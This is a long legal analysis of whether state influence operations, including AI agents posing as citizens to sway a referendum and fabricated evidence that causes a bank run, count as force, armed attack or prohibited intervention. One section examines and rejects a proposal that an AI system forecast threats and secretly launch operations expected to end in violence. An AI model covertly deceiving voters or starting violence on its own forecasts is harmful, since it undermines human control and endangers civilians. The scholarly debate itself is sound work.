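A bank with 90 billion in deposits, 15 billion in cash and 85 billion in loans has 10 billion in capital. If it can sell loans at 80% of their value, it stays solvent until customers have withdrawn 55 billion. At 60%, the limit drops to 30 billion, a third of all deposits. Fabricated evidence of insolvency released by State A's agents would frighten depositors and make buyers offer less for the loans, and the resulting run could make a solvent bank insolvent.

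Depositors can now withdraw their money very quickly. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California withdrew $42 billion in a single day, about a quarter of its deposits. The bank had suffered real losses, so the case shows how fast a modern run can be, but not whether false rumours could cause one. In February 2025, after showing AI-generated rumours to bank customers, the British research groups Say No to Disinfo and Fenimore Harper reported that about 60% said they were at least somewhat likely to move their money. Survey answers are a weak guide to behaviour, but even a small share of those customers moving their money could be enough to cause a run.

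The nearest real precedent is a bank run in Bulgaria. In June 2014, a week after a run on another large bank, customers withdrew some 800 million leva (about €400 million) from First Investment Bank in one day. The authorities blamed an organised campaign of false emails and text messages and arrested several people. The European Commission approved a support line of 3.3 billion leva, the queues shrank and the bank survived. Bulgaria's central bank spoke of an attempt to destabilise the state, but the government treated the episode as a crime and a banking problem.

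A central bank can usually stop a run like this by lending to the bank against its loans at close to their full value, so that the bank doesn't have to sell them. The same lie could therefore cause two days of disruption or a national banking crisis, depending on how well State B responds.

### The market case as sabotage

State B would compare the operation to an attack on the bank's computers. Customers cannot withdraw their wages whether panic or malware has emptied the bank. Both operations are sudden and secret, and both target a single country. Investigators could also measure the withdrawals precisely. State B therefore has a stronger argument than in the persuasion case on immediacy and measurability, two of the factors governments use to judge force.

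The Tallinn experts considered economic coercion indirect and observed that sanctions may take weeks or months to have a significant effect. A bank run takes hours, so State B can fairly say that this part of their reasoning doesn't apply to its case.

The remaining gap between the lie and the loss is the depositors' own decisions to withdraw their money. Those who acted first believed the fabricated evidence, so they did not make an informed choice. Some who joined the queue later may have known that the story was false, but withdrew because they saw everyone else doing so. Their decision was informed but hardly free, since they could have lost their savings by waiting. State A set out to provoke these withdrawals, so it would be odd if it could avoid responsibility by pointing to them.

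The comparison fails mainly because the means differ. State A damaged no records and broke into no system, and the bank's computers carried out customers' instructions until the cash ran out. State B might cite agents burning down the bank's archive as a conventional operation with the same effects. State A will cite agents telephoning depositors with a rumour, which is plainly a closer match.

### The market case as an embargo

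State A's lawyers would say that their government applied economic pressure, which states have twice declined to include in the ban on force. The harm reached State B through thousands of private decisions to sell assets or withdraw money, as it does when investors leave a country under sanctions.

This comparison also has a weakness. A state that imposes an embargo withholds its own goods or money. In the market case, State A withheld nothing of its own, and no government claims a general freedom to forge another country's bank records. An embargo is also usually public, so the target knows who is responsible and what it would have to do to end the pressure. State B received no demand and had no one to negotiate with. The delegates of 1964 worried that a wide definition would make ordinary trade policy unlawful, but a rule limited to fabricated financial evidence would not do that.

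Even so, these points show only that the operation was wrongful, not that it was a use of force. The 1970 delegates left the worst kinds of economic pressure to the rule against intervention, and an operation that produces the same result through deception seems to fall under that rule too.

### How long the harm lasts

For governments that have not ruled out treating economic harm as a use of force, the answer may depend on how long the harm lasts, since duration is a factor in severity under the *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare*.

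If State B's market fell by 20% and recovered before the end of the day, hardly any government would call the operation a use of force. American exchanges stop trading for the rest of the day when the S&P 500 falls that far, which gives investors time to check a rumour. A lasting fall would not by itself make the operation a use of force either. The Dow Jones index lost 22.6% on 19 October 1987 and took nearly two years to return to its earlier peak, but the American economy kept growing. A fall in share prices doesn't show that a country's payment system has stopped working.

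The failure of the largest bank is therefore more important for State B's claim than the 20%. Suppose its collapse froze payments across the country for three weeks, so that employers could not pay wages and hospitals could not buy drugs. State B would have something close to what Norway calls severe disruption to the functioning of the state, and a Dutch adviser could hardly deny that the economic impact was very serious. Norwegian and Dutch lawyers might disagree about whether it matters that no computer was sabotaged. American and Israeli lawyers would still look for physical harm, and might find it if patients died for lack of medicine, but State B would have to prove a longer chain of causes.

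When reversibility counts, a quick rescue can weaken the victim's legal claim. If State B's central bank saves the bank, the harm is small and the claim is weaker, even though State A did the same thing. The French position partly addresses this problem because it counts an operation's "actual or intended effects". A lawyer applying it could consider the collapse that State A intended, if captured records showed that State A had aimed to bring down the banking system and not merely to profit from a day of falling prices.

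Most governments would probably not call the operation a use of force, given that it involved a run on one bank, a 20% fall and no hacking. Their view could change if State A's agents had also locked the bank's ledger, so that State B could not reopen the bank after the panic.

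## Armed attack and the right of self-defence

Suppose State A's agents had lied about the bank's finances and locked its ledger, and most governments agreed that this was a use of force. On the majority view, State B still could not lawfully respond with force unless the operation was grave enough to be an armed attack under Article 51 of the UN Charter.

### The gap between force and armed attack

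The main authority for distinguishing armed attacks from other uses of force is the Nicaragua judgment, in which the International Court of Justice described armed attacks as the "most grave" forms of the use of force. El Salvador's rebels were receiving weapons through Nicaragua, but the Court held that supplying rebels, even where it counts as force, is not an armed attack. El Salvador therefore had no right of self-defence, and the United States could not rely on collective self-defence on its behalf. Sending armed bands across the border would be an armed attack if their actions were as serious as an attack by a regular army.

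The gap is meant to stop small clashes from growing into wars. William Taft, then the US State Department's legal adviser, argued in 2004 that it instead makes violence more likely, because a hostile state can carry out a series of small attacks without risking a military response. The United States recognises no such gap, but its position, reproduced in CCDCOE's *Self-defence*, still requires any response to be necessary and proportionate.

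If the locked ledger was force, an American lawyer could therefore go straight to what military response was necessary, while a Dutch lawyer would first have to show that the operation was grave enough to be an armed attack. The American view is less permissive in practice because the United States looks mainly for physical harm when deciding what counts as force. A government could easily justify a military reply to the bank run only if it combined Dutch openness to treating economic harm as force with the American view of self-defence, and neither country does so.

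Under most published positions, a cyber operation is an armed attack when it kills or seriously injures people or causes extensive damage. Denmark's example is disabling air traffic control so that planes crash, and New Zealand's is disabling the cooling of a nuclear reactor. Some governments go further. Singapore would consider a long outage of critical infrastructure, and Ireland thinks that a loss of function could suffice in exceptional circumstances. France includes "considerable physical or economic damage", which makes its position the most useful for State B in the market case. But France also excludes uses of force whose effects are limited or reversible, so State B's argument would probably fail if the bank were rescued quickly.

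None of these governments mentions a changed vote. False medical advice that kills several thousand people is the influence operation most likely to qualify as an armed attack. Germany's position helps State B because Germany counts injury and death "including as an indirect effect" when assessing an armed attack. State B would still need to prove that the advice caused the deaths.

### Adding up a campaign of years

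An adversary might carry out a series of attacks that are each too small to count as an armed attack. The accumulation of events doctrine treats such a series as one armed attack. France and Singapore accept the doctrine for cyber operations if the attacks come from one actor or from several acting together. The International Court of Justice has considered it without clearly endorsing it. In the *Oil Platforms* case between Iran and the United States (2003), the court found that the incidents the United States relied on did not amount to an armed attack even when taken together.

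Suppose that over six years State A's agents interfere in two elections and a referendum, start three short bank runs, and spread false medical advice that kills 40 people a year. The 240 deaths are comparable to the loss of an airliner, so State B has a serious argument that it has suffered an armed attack if it can connect the deaths to one campaign. The interference in the votes adds little to that argument, because accumulation can make up for a lack of scale but does not turn persuasion into force. State B might point out that neither France nor Singapore expressly requires each incident to be a use of force. But both require the combined result to be as grave as an armed attack, and interference in three votes is no more comparable to one than interference in a single referendum.

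The bank runs fall somewhere between the two, because a French lawyer could add up their economic damage but a Finnish lawyer would find no physical harm.

If State B can show that another lethal operation is coming, it can present force as a way to prevent that operation rather than as punishment for the last one. But after six years of the campaign, State B has a weaker case for using force now, because it has had plenty of time to try other remedies. It must also prove who was behind each incident it wants to count. The Dutch government, for example, rules out self-defence without convincing proof of who was responsible.

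### What force could be necessary

A state that suffers an armed attack may use force in self-defence only if that force is necessary, meaning that no peaceful alternative would reasonably protect the state, and proportionate. Both requirements come from customary law, and Article 51 mentions neither. The state must also report its action to the UN Security Council, and its right to self-defence is suspended once the Council has taken effective measures.

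If the persuasion case were an armed attack and State B discovered it before the vote, platforms could remove the accounts, and an AI company could cut off State A's access to its model. State B could publish samples of the conversations, tell voters how to recognise the agents, and seize any servers used in the operation on its own territory. These measures would not undo the effects of every conversation, but they could prevent many new ones without killing anybody.

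According to Roscini's (2026) review of the law in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, State B need not try every alternative to force first, as long as it could reasonably expect them to fail. When an attack is under way, there is also a very strong presumption that peaceful measures are inadequate. That presumption makes sense when tanks are crossing a border, because a diplomatic protest won't stop them, but it fits the persuasion case poorly because removing an account does stop the conversation. The United States said in 2021 that states should consider whether cyber defences short of force would be enough, even against an actual armed attack.

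State A might instead run its own model in its own data centre and reach voters through an encrypted messaging service whose owner refuses to help. Ten days before the referendum, State B might consider bombing the data centre. But State B could still warn the public or postpone the referendum, and State A could have copies of the model running elsewhere within hours. If the strike would not stop the conversations, it would not meet the requirement of necessity. Disabling the servers remotely looks more sensible, but if this caused no damage, it might not be a use of force, and State B would more naturally justify it as a countermeasure than as self-defence.

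Self-defence must also be proportionate. On one reading, the response must roughly match the attack in scale and effects, so a strike that killed 20 technicians in response to an operation that killed nobody would fail. Roscini prefers the more common reading, which measures the response against its defensive purpose, because a victim may need more force to stop an attack than the attacker used to start it. Even on that reading, the amount of damage helps show whether the response has become punishment. The target must be a legitimate military one too. In *Oil Platforms* the Court required the United States to show this of the platforms it had attacked, and it would be hard to show of a data centre that also stores hospital records.

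Force is therefore hard to justify as necessary against a campaign that consists only of persuasion. The lethal medical advice is a closer case, but a public warning would usually save more lives than force would.

### Before, during and after the vote

A strike in response to an influence operation can be unlawful because of its timing, even if the operation was an armed attack. The general rules in the table follow Roscini's account.

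| When State B strikes | General rule | Persuasion case |
|---|---|---|
| State A might attack one day | No right of self-defence | State B may not strike because State A owns capable agents |
| An attack is imminent | Many scholars and several governments allow force, but the point remains disputed | State B must show that it has no time for warnings or account removals |
| The attack is under way | The right is clearest | State B must still explain why peaceful measures would not work |
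| The attack is over and no other is foreseeable | Force is a reprisal unless it follows within a reasonable time | A strike months after the count is unlawful |
| The attack is over but belongs to a continuing campaign | Force may prevent the next attack | State B needs evidence of another operation, such as plans for the next election |

The classic test of imminence comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that British forces destroyed in 1837 for supplying rebels in Canada. The US secretary of state, Daniel Webster, demanded that Britain show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Australia applies a looser test, under which a state may act when the attacker is clearly committed to attacking and the victim would otherwise lose its last chance to defend itself effectively. The Australian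 government had in mind a cyberattack that could kill many people in a split second.

State B could adapt that argument, since it can protect the referendum only until the polls close. But the deadline does not remove the alternatives, and a vote, unlike a crashing aircraft, can be postponed or repeated.

After the vote, State B might compare the result to an occupation, but the comparison is weak. An invader that has stopped shooting is still attacking as long as it holds the territory, and State A's preferred policy likewise remains in force. However, State A holds nothing that State B needs soldiers to recover, and State B's own parliament or courts may be able to order a new vote.

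Investigators might need months to establish that State A was responsible. Lawyers accept some delay for this, though less once the attack has ended. In the Nicaragua case, the Court found that American action was not necessary because it began months after the Salvadoran rebels' main offensive had been completely repulsed. Some scholars, including Yoram Dinstein, would permit an armed reprisal that aims to deter further attacks. Most scholars reject this, and most governments would see a strike after the referendum as retaliation.

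### "Perpetual self-defence"

In *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity* (2022), Grimal and Pollard propose relaxing these limits on timing, and they base their argument on influence operations. They observe that states constantly try to manipulate one another and conclude that every state is always on the defensive, which they call "perpetual self-defense". Their mildest example is the BBC World Service, which they suggest could be seen as protecting British interests by promoting them abroad. They also describe "self-defense by proxy", in which a state uses influence to make a foreign population turn to violence against a future aggressor.

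They accept that current law does not generally allow force against a distant threat. If a state expects an attack in 2029, it can hardly claim in 2021 that force is its last resort. Their solution is to let an advanced AI system forecast how events will unfold. If the system calculates that an attack will come unless the state acts, the state could treat early action as its last resort. The proposal has three steps:

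1. The AI verifies that a grave and credible threat exists.
2. It determines that acting now is the last resort, judged in the light of everything it predicts.
3. It confirms that the action is aimed only at military objectives and would not cause excessive civilian harm, and it considers the cost of rebuilding afterwards.

Grimal and Pollard test this on an imaginary island, Europa, whose rival Hegemone has spent 15 years building up its forces, has probed Europa's networks and is now assembling troops nearby. They conclude that the present rules would not allow Europa to strike. Europa could try to persuade Hegemone's citizens to change their country's course. Grimal and Pollard regard such persuasion as perpetual self-defence and outside the law on force. Under their proposal, Europa's AI could go further and secretly start an operation expected to end in violence. They leave open whether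 the AI should also be able to authorise a direct attack.

Proponents of perpetual self-defence have a reasonable point about the danger of waiting. A nuclear state that must see the missiles before it acts may have little left to defend, and a leaflet campaign is better than an air war. But ordinary persuasion is not force, so it needs no right of self-defence. A state needs that right only when it wants to cause violence, and then it must be responding to an armed attack, or at least an imminent one, which a claim of perpetual self-defence does not establish.

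The forecast does not fill that gap. Grimal and Pollard compare their system to a chess engine but concede that the real world has far more variables than a chessboard. More computing power would not solve a deeper problem. If influence can turn Hegemone away from war, Europa has an alternative to force, and the better the AI is at finding such alternatives, the harder it becomes to call violence the last resort.

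Other governments would also be unable to check the claim. Germany insists that a state acting in self-defence must explain its decision comprehensibly to the Security Council. Grimal and Pollard value their AI partly because it can reason in ways that humans cannot follow, which conflicts with that duty. Roscini doubts that anyone could easily translate necessity and proportionality into code, because both depend heavily on context.

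The third step is also a problem because an operation that incites civilians to fight uses them as its instrument. Even if the operation is aimed at a barracks, the soldiers there will shoot the civilians. Grimal and Pollard acknowledge that it may be hard to show that targeting a population in this way is proportionate.

The proposal would also help State A. Its leaders could say that their AI had predicted a war if State B's referendum did not produce the result they wanted, and then call three million deceptive conversations self-defence.

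### The objection to Article 51 in cyberspace

Some governments have resisted bringing self-defence into discussions of cyberspace. A UN group of government experts failed to agree on a report in 2017, partly because some members objected to applying Article 51 explicitly. According to the Congressional Research Service, they argued that doing so would militarise cyberspace. In an objection published that June, Cuba refused to equate the malicious use of information technology with an armed attack, and warned that states claiming to be victims would use the comparison to justify punishing others by force. Russia and China reportedly shared Cuba's objection.

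The worry about abuse is fair, because a powerful state can announce that it has identified an attacker without showing its evidence. Brazil has a similar concern about persistent, low-level military action by states acting alone. But it responds by interpreting self-defence narrowly, which seems better than ruling it out for cyber operations. If hackers brought down several airliners, ruling it out would deny the victim a right that it would have if the same planes had been shot down. The armed forces of Iran, a US adversary, also reserve a right of self-defence against cyber operations as grave as a conventional armed attack.

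In 2021 a later UN group, with Russian and Chinese members, affirmed that the UN Charter applies in its entirety. That must include Article 51, although the group's report referred only indirectly to a right to take measures that the Charter recognises. Russia and China's caution about self-defence is useful when it comes to influence operations. Both countries define information war broadly, and a government that combined their definition with a broad right of self-defence could claim that a foreign broadcaster was carrying out an armed attack against it.

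### NATO's Article 5

If State B belonged to NATO, it could ask its allies for help under Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty. The article treats an armed attack on one member in Europe or North America as an attack on all, and refers to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. NATO's governments therefore cannot create a right to use force by deciding that an influence operation was an armed attack. Even an armed attack would not oblige every ally to fight, because each must take only "such action as it deems necessary". Under the Nicaragua judgment, the victim must also declare that it has been attacked and ask for assistance before others may defend it by force.

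Article 4 fits the persuasion case much better. It provides for allies to consult whenever a member believes its political independence is under threat, even without an armed attack. Allies can also expel diplomats or share evidence without invoking either article.

Meer's *Is NATO's Article 5 sufficient in the age of hybrid threats* traces how NATO has gradually widened the range of acts that might lead it to invoke Article 5. In 2016 the allies said they could invoke the article in response to hybrid warfare, which mixes military and non-military methods. In 2021 they added that significant cyber activities might together amount to an armed attack, in effect adopting the accumulation argument. Their 2022 Strategic Concept covered single and cumulative cyber activities, as well as hybrid operations. The allies would decide case by case whether to invoke the article.

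NATO includes disinformation in its definition of hybrid threats, alongside cyberattacks, economic pressure and irregular armed groups, but this doesn't mean disinformation alone could trigger Article 5. A false broadcast that accompanies an invasion is part of an armed attack, but one made on its own is not. Kerry Buck, a former Canadian ambassador to NATO, told a parliamentary committee that Article 5 is embedded in the law of self-defence. In the same testimony, published by openparliament.ca, she placed Russian disinformation campaigns in the "grey zone" where most of the tools are not armed attacks.

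NATO allies also face a political obstacle because they decide by consensus, which the ambiguity of hybrid operations may make hard to reach (Colom Piella, 2024). In July 2024 a NATO official said that no member had yet asked for protection over hybrid operations or cyberattacks, according to RBC-Ukraine's *NATO outlines possible response scenarios*.

The alliance's most recent statements have not made the threshold clearer. NATO's *The Ankara Summit Declaration*, which its leaders issued on 8 July 2026, reaffirms that "an attack on one is an attack on all" and mentions hybrid threats only in a separate paragraph about the wider security environment. That phrase omits the word "armed", which is still in the treaty. On 2 December 2026 a journalist asked NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, how far Russia could go. Primorske novice's *Rutte* (2026) reports his reply that the alliance is always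 somewhat ambiguous about Article 5 because it does not want the outer limit to be too clear, and that the Russians know where that limit is.

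## Coercion and prohibited intervention

The rule against intervention fits State B's case better than the rules on force do, because it protects a country's political choices and doesn't require anything resembling a military attack. But it covers only coercive interference, and State A's agents just talked to voters. Lawyers disagree about whether talk can coerce a state, and few governments have given a clear answer.

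### A reserved matter and coercion

In the Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice held that an intervention is prohibited if it uses coercion on a matter that each state may "decide freely". A matter falls within this reserved domain if international law leaves the state some discretion over it, so the domain shrinks as states accept new obligations. No government has discretion to incite genocide, for example, so a foreign state that shut down an army's social media accounts to stop such incitement would not be committing a prohibited intervention, although it might be violating sovereignty.

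A referendum falls within the reserved domain. Lipovský (2024), in *Suitability of the Principle of Non-Intervention to Regulate Cyber Information Operations*, quotes the Tallinn experts' view that an operation need not target state infrastructure or activities if it is designed to undermine the state's authority over a reserved matter. This answers an objection State A might raise, that its agents approached private citizens and did not target the state. The objection is weaker for a referendum than for an election because referendum voters make the decision themselves instead of choosing the people who will make it.

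Coercion is the harder element. The Court called it the "very essence" of prohibited intervention but did not define it. Giving money and intelligence to an armed movement was enough to qualify. The United States had also suspended aid, cut Nicaragua's sugar quota and imposed a trade embargo, but the Court held in one sentence, without giving reasons, that it could not regard this economic pressure as intervention. Covert persuasion resembles neither funding rebels nor restricting trade, so the judgment gives State B little direct help.

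### Rule 66 of the Tallinn Manual

Rule 66 of the 2017 Tallinn Manual forbids a state to intervene, "including by cyber means", in another state's internal or external affairs. The manual's experts defined coercion as an affirmative act designed to deprive a state of its freedom of choice, so that it acts, or refrains from acting, against its will. They distinguished this from persuasion, criticism, public diplomacy and propaganda, which influence a state's voluntary actions without compelling them. Smulders (2026) observes in *International law and the challenge of disinformation* that this approach is narrower than that of the 2013 edition, whose examples of intervention included false news on the eve of an election.

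The experts did not apply the distinction strictly. Elsewhere in the 2017 edition, they wrote that propaganda designed to incite civil unrest would likely be a prohibited intervention. Such propaganda doesn't compel its readers in any ordinary sense, so the experts evidently accepted that words can coerce a state through what its citizens do.

They agreed that an operation can breach the rule even if it fails. Most thought that the intervening state must intend to coerce, but that the victim need not know about the operation and the causal link can be indirect. State B therefore does not lose its claim because its government noticed nothing until after the count, or because the agents affected the result only through the choices of three million voters.

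### Coercion as extortion

Part of the difficulty is that lawyers use the word "coercion" for two different ways of overriding a state's will. Marko Milanovic proposed separating them in 2023, and Smulders applies both of Milanovic's models to disinformation. Coercion as extortion works in steps:

1. State A demands something that falls within State B's reserved domain.
2. State A threatens harm if State B refuses. The harm can concern an unrelated subject, such as trade.
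3. If State B refuses, State A may carry out the threat to change its mind.

In 2017 Saudi Arabia and its allies gave Qatar a list of thirteen demands, including the closure of the broadcaster Al Jazeera, and backed them with flight bans and trade restrictions. Qatar refused, and the coalition eventually gave up. Under this model, that failure does not affect whether the pressure was coercive, because otherwise a state would lose the law's protection by resisting. A bluff can also be coercive, since a state may give in to a threat it believes.

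Lawyers disagree about what kind of harm the threat must involve. The narrowest view includes only force, support for rebels and anything else states have specifically agreed on. A wider view includes any harm that would violate the rights of the target or its nationals. Milanovic would also include severe harm that is lawful in itself, by analogy with blackmail. Asking an acquaintance for money is usually lawful, and so is telling his wife about his affair, but in many countries it is a crime to threaten to tell her unless he pays. Western governments have resisted a rule this wide because it could prohibit some of their sanctions.

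False information can make a threat more believable. Smulders imagines a state that demands territory under threat of nuclear attack and supports the threat with fabricated footage of its preparations. Even forceful persuasion is outside this model if it involves no threat.

### Coercion as control

Under the control model, State A acts directly on one of State B's reserved matters, without making a demand or threat, and deprives State B of the ability to carry out its own choice. Similarly, police can seize money from a bank account without asking the owner for anything, and the owner may not find out until later.

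This model explains several accepted cases of intervention that the extortion model cannot. A state that finances foreign rebels intervenes even if it demands nothing from their government, because that government loses control of part of its territory. Many lawyers also regard premature recognition of a breakaway state as intervention.

Hacking a vote count fits the control model closely. If State A's hackers change the totals, State B's officials will declare a result that the voters did not choose. The operation works best when nobody notices, so requiring the victim to know about it would make no sense. Wheatley, in *Cyber Operations Targeting Democracy*, quotes senior American and British legal officials who said in 2016 and 2018 that altering another country's election results breaches the rule against intervention.

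Intention matters more when coercion means taking away a state's control than in extortion, where the demand reveals the intention. Suppose State A plants malicious software in State B's military network, and the software spreads to the election commission and disrupts a vote. State A has taken away some of State B's control without meaning to. New Zealand and Germany would not call this intervention, because both require an intention to intervene. The amount of control lost probably matters too, since hacking one voting machine is less serious than changing the national result.

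Covert persuasion fits neither model easily. It lacks the threat that extortion requires, and voters still cast their own ballots and officials still count them accurately. Milanovic, whom Smulders quotes, thinks that disinformation can in principle severely impair a state's control over its political system. But the effect is hard to measure, so it is difficult for governments to agree on a threshold. CCDCOE's *Prohibition of intervention*, an entry in the Cyber Law Toolkit, is firmer, stating that persuasion or propaganda alone is insufficient whether coercion means compelling a state or depriving it of control.

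### The argument that deception coerces

The American lawyer Gary Corn makes the fullest argument for State B in *Covert Deception, Strategic Fraud, and the Rule of Prohibited Intervention*. He starts from the rule's purpose, which is to protect a state's free will over its own affairs. National legal systems treat deception as a way to override free will, and sometimes accept it in place of force. Under the common law, a burglar who gets into a house by deception has "broken" in, and English law has treated obtaining goods by a trick as a form of theft since at least 1779. Corn concludes that states should regard covert deception as a means of coercion, with a strong presumption against any that targets voters.

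The premise about the rule's purpose is sound, and the Court's wording supports it. The argument that deception amounts to coercion is weaker. Corn cites the international definition of human trafficking, which covers recruitment by force "or other forms of coercion", by fraud, or by deception. Listing deception separately suggests that the drafters considered it different from coercion. Corn can reply that both destroy consent, but the rule on intervention, as the Court stated it, mentions only coercion.

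The common law has also traditionally distinguished a lie about what someone is agreeing to from a lie about the reasons for agreeing. If an agent tells voters that the poll is on Thursday when it is on Wednesday, or that a cross beside "yes" counts as "no", they lose their votes almost as surely as if a hacker had deleted them, but a voter who hears a false argument about taxes still knows what the ballot means. The distinction is not decisive, since Corn notes that American courts and legislatures have moved away from it in rape law, but it would give cautious governments a workable starting point.

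Wheatley (2021), in *Foreign Interference in Elections under the Non-Intervention Principle*, reaches a result similar to Corn's by defining coercion directly. Under Wheatley's definition, a state coerces another when it wants a particular act from that state, intends to make certain of getting it, and uses a threat, force or "coercive manipulation", and the other state complies. Wheatley concludes that fake news designed to change how people vote is always coercive.

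That conclusion seems broader than the definition supports. Unlike a hacker who changes the vote totals, an operator who hopes to sway a few percent of voters can hardly be certain of the result. The definition also includes the state doing what the foreign power wanted, although the Tallinn experts agreed that a failed operation can breach the rule.

Lipovský puts more weight on the concealment of the source. Voters can allow for a foreign government's motives when it speaks openly, but when its agents pose as citizens, they take the message for a contribution to their own debate. Michael Schmitt made the same point about the Russian accounts that posed as Americans before the 2016 presidential election. He argued that voters could not fairly evaluate what they heard if they didn't know it came from a foreign power.

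An advantage of this argument is that it doesn't depend on whether the message was false. In the persuasion case, the agents certainly lied about who they were, but their other claims might all have been accurate.

### Voters remain free

The law professor Jens David Ohlin accepts that Russia used deception in 2016 but argues, in a passage Lipovský quotes, that "deception is not the same thing as coercion". For Ohlin, coercion depends on the method, not the result. A deceived voter can still check a claim, ask a friend or ignore the advice without punishment. According to Smulders, Marco Roscini similarly argues that false information influences a decision without bending or replacing the decision-maker's will.

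Lipovský answers that some governments judge coercion by scale and effects. State B could add that the rule protects the state's choice, not each voter's. If 60,000 people switch sides in a close referendum, the country takes a different course even though most of those who talked with an agent voted as they had always intended. This is a good reason not to dismiss the claim just because most voters resisted. But an open speech by a foreign president might also move 60,000 votes, and nobody thinks the speech is coercive. State B still has to show that State A did something wrong to the voters it persuaded, and the false identities are its best evidence.

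Another objection is that states have always practised propaganda. Corn notes that, by some counts, the Soviet Union alone carried out more than 10,000 disinformation operations during the Cold War, and that the United States also used deception. States have generally rejected proposals to ban propaganda aimed at other countries, so it is hard to find a customary rule against such propaganda.

The history is more mixed than this suggests. In the 1936 broadcasting convention, governments agreed to stop broadcasts that incited people in another country to disturb its internal order. In 1989 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution, by 113 votes to 23 with 11 abstentions, condemning outside activities "that intend to sway the results" of national elections. The resolution's breadth limits how much it helps State B. It doesn't mention coercion, so read literally it condemns an ambassador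 who openly praises a candidate. It is also non-binding, and 23 governments opposed it, which makes it weak evidence of a general custom. The older treaties dealt mainly with incitement to revolt, which is much closer to supporting rebels than a chat about a referendum is.

The objection about breadth is the most serious one for a government that values free speech. If influencing foreign voters counted as intervention, the rule would be too broad, like Russia and China's definition of information war. A ruler could call a critical foreign broadcaster or a human rights campaign unlawful and take countermeasures against the state behind it.

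Corn tries to meet this objection by excluding open influence, which the target government can put in context and answer. But a secrecy test has its own problems. If a democracy secretly funded an independent newspaper in a dictatorship, and the paper printed only accurate reports, most people would hesitate to put that funding in the same category as three million fake citizens. A rule that required both a hidden source and deliberate falsehood would protect the newspaper, but it would also excuse State A if its agents had lied only about who they were.

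In the Lieber Institute's *Hybrid Threats and Grey Zone Conflict Symposium* (2024), Ido Kilovaty accepts that the Russian operation of 2016 was not coercion in the traditional sense, since Russia issued no ultimatum, and proposes adding disruption and manipulation as alternatives to coercion. This would extend the prohibition on intervention to covert persuasion, but Kilovaty does not say when manipulation becomes illegitimate, the question on which broadcasters and campaigners would most need guidance. Governments have shown no interest in dropping the coercion requirement.

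### What governments have said about disinformation and votes

Governments agree that a state may not falsify another country's election results, but they disagree about operations that influence what voters think. The table lists examples that governments have described in published positions as possible or actual violations.

| Government | Example of intervention |
|---|---|
| New Zealand (2020) | Manipulating the vote tally, depriving many people of their vote, or a long disinformation campaign that significantly undermines public health efforts in a pandemic |
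| Germany (2021) | Disinformation that deliberately incites riots or civil strife and so significantly impedes an election |
| Norway (2021) | Leaking hacked material to influence public opinion unduly and alter an election result |
| United Kingdom (2022) | Some covert operations that interfere with electoral processes |
| Poland (2022) | Broad disinformation campaigns that affect a sovereign function |
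| Austria (2024) | A large disinformation campaign about government corruption that brings the government down |

Germany compares a cyber operation's scale and effects with those of coercion by other means, and requires that the target's will be "manifestly bent". It expressly excludes sharp criticism and persistent attempts to win another state over through discussion. It treats disinformation that incites riots as comparable to support for insurgents, so the violence seems to be much of the reason such disinformation counts as coercion. The German government has also mentioned seriously eroding public trust in the political system and dissuading large groups of citizens from voting. Lipovský points out that this leaves open the case of people who still vote, but differently.

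Austria's example, which Smulders quotes, is the most useful for State B. In it, the foreign state uses only words, nobody riots, and the damage is the population's loss of trust in its leaders. A changed referendum result is a comparable loss. But the example involves false claims about the government, so it doesn't establish that a false identity is enough.

British officials have moved towards the control model. In 2022 the attorney general said that disruptive operations might be coercive even if nobody could identify a specific act that the state had been forced to take or prevented from taking. The examples concerned computer systems, such as those that count votes or register voters.

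Other positions contain broad definitions but no example of persuasion. The Czech Republic's *Position paper on the application of international law in cyberspace* compares scale and effects and names elections as an internal affair. In a passage that Smulders quotes, the Czech government adds that coercion can deprive a state of control "directly or indirectly". The European Union's declaration of November 2024 also covers direct and indirect intervention. That wording helps State B answer the objection that State A acted only on private citizens, but it does not establish whether deceiving them is coercive. Costa Rica (2023) has one of the loosest tests, under which a coercive intention, method or effect would be enough.

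Benincasa (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Disinformation and International Law*, lists Canada and Finland among the governments that do not think disinformation can be coercive. That may overstate Canada's position. Canada defines coercive activity as activity designed to deprive a state of its freedom of choice, which could include covert deception if one accepts Corn's argument.

Lipovský seems right that nothing in the rule against intervention excludes campaigns that target voters, but that states have not confirmed that it covers them. Lipovský recommends that governments say explicitly that coercion can be indirect, that scale and reach matter more than method, and that hidden operations differ from open ones.

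### The persuasion case

The extortion model doesn't fit the persuasion case, because State A demanded nothing. It would fit if State A had threatened to turn the referendum against State B's government unless the government cancelled a treaty. That threat could be coercive even if State A never began to carry it out, as long as State B had reason to believe it.

Under the control model, much depends on what the agents told the voters:

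- If they gave false polling dates or misdescribed the ballot, State B has a strong claim. New Zealand counts depriving a significant part of the electorate of its vote, and Germany's concern about citizens who stay away from the polls supports the same result.
- If they spread invented scandals or forged documents, State B can rely on Austria's example and on Corn and Wheatley, while State A will cite Ohlin and the Tallinn experts.
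- If their arguments were honest and only their identities were false, State B has to rely on secrecy alone. Schmitt and Lipovský support it, but no government in the table clearly does, though Britain's reference to covert operations leaves some room.

Smulders proposes judging such operations by their scale and intensity, methods and intention together. State B would probably succeed under this approach because State A reached three million voters, gave every agent a false identity and set out to decide a national question. But Smulders describes the method for assessing scale as, at best, a proposal for what the law should become.

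State B therefore has a respectable claim of intervention, much stronger than its claim of force. It would not need to prove how many votes changed, because even a failed attempt can count, although the size of the effect would still matter to governments that require severity. A cautious legal adviser would tell State B's government to expect open support from some allies and silence from many others.

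### The market case

In the market case, State A made no demand, so State B again has to rely on the control model. The case would be straightforward if State A had threatened to make State B's largest bank fail unless State B abolished a tariff, because forging the bank's records is far from the ordinary trade pressure that Western governments want to keep lawful, and the bank's collapse would be severe.

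State B's lawyers must first identify the choice that the state lost. A state's choice of economic system and its policy for keeping banks open are reserved matters, though the survival of a private bank is not in itself one. A run on the largest bank could force the central bank to lend billions within hours and the government to guarantee deposits or close the stock exchange, which officials would never have chosen to do. The market case is therefore closer to the Tallinn definition of coercion than the persuasion case, where no official had to act against their will.

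Australia's position also supports State B. It lists cyber activities that interfere with the stability of another state's financial system as a violation, alongside manipulating elections. The wording leaves some doubt about whether "cyber activities" include posting lies online without disrupting any computer.

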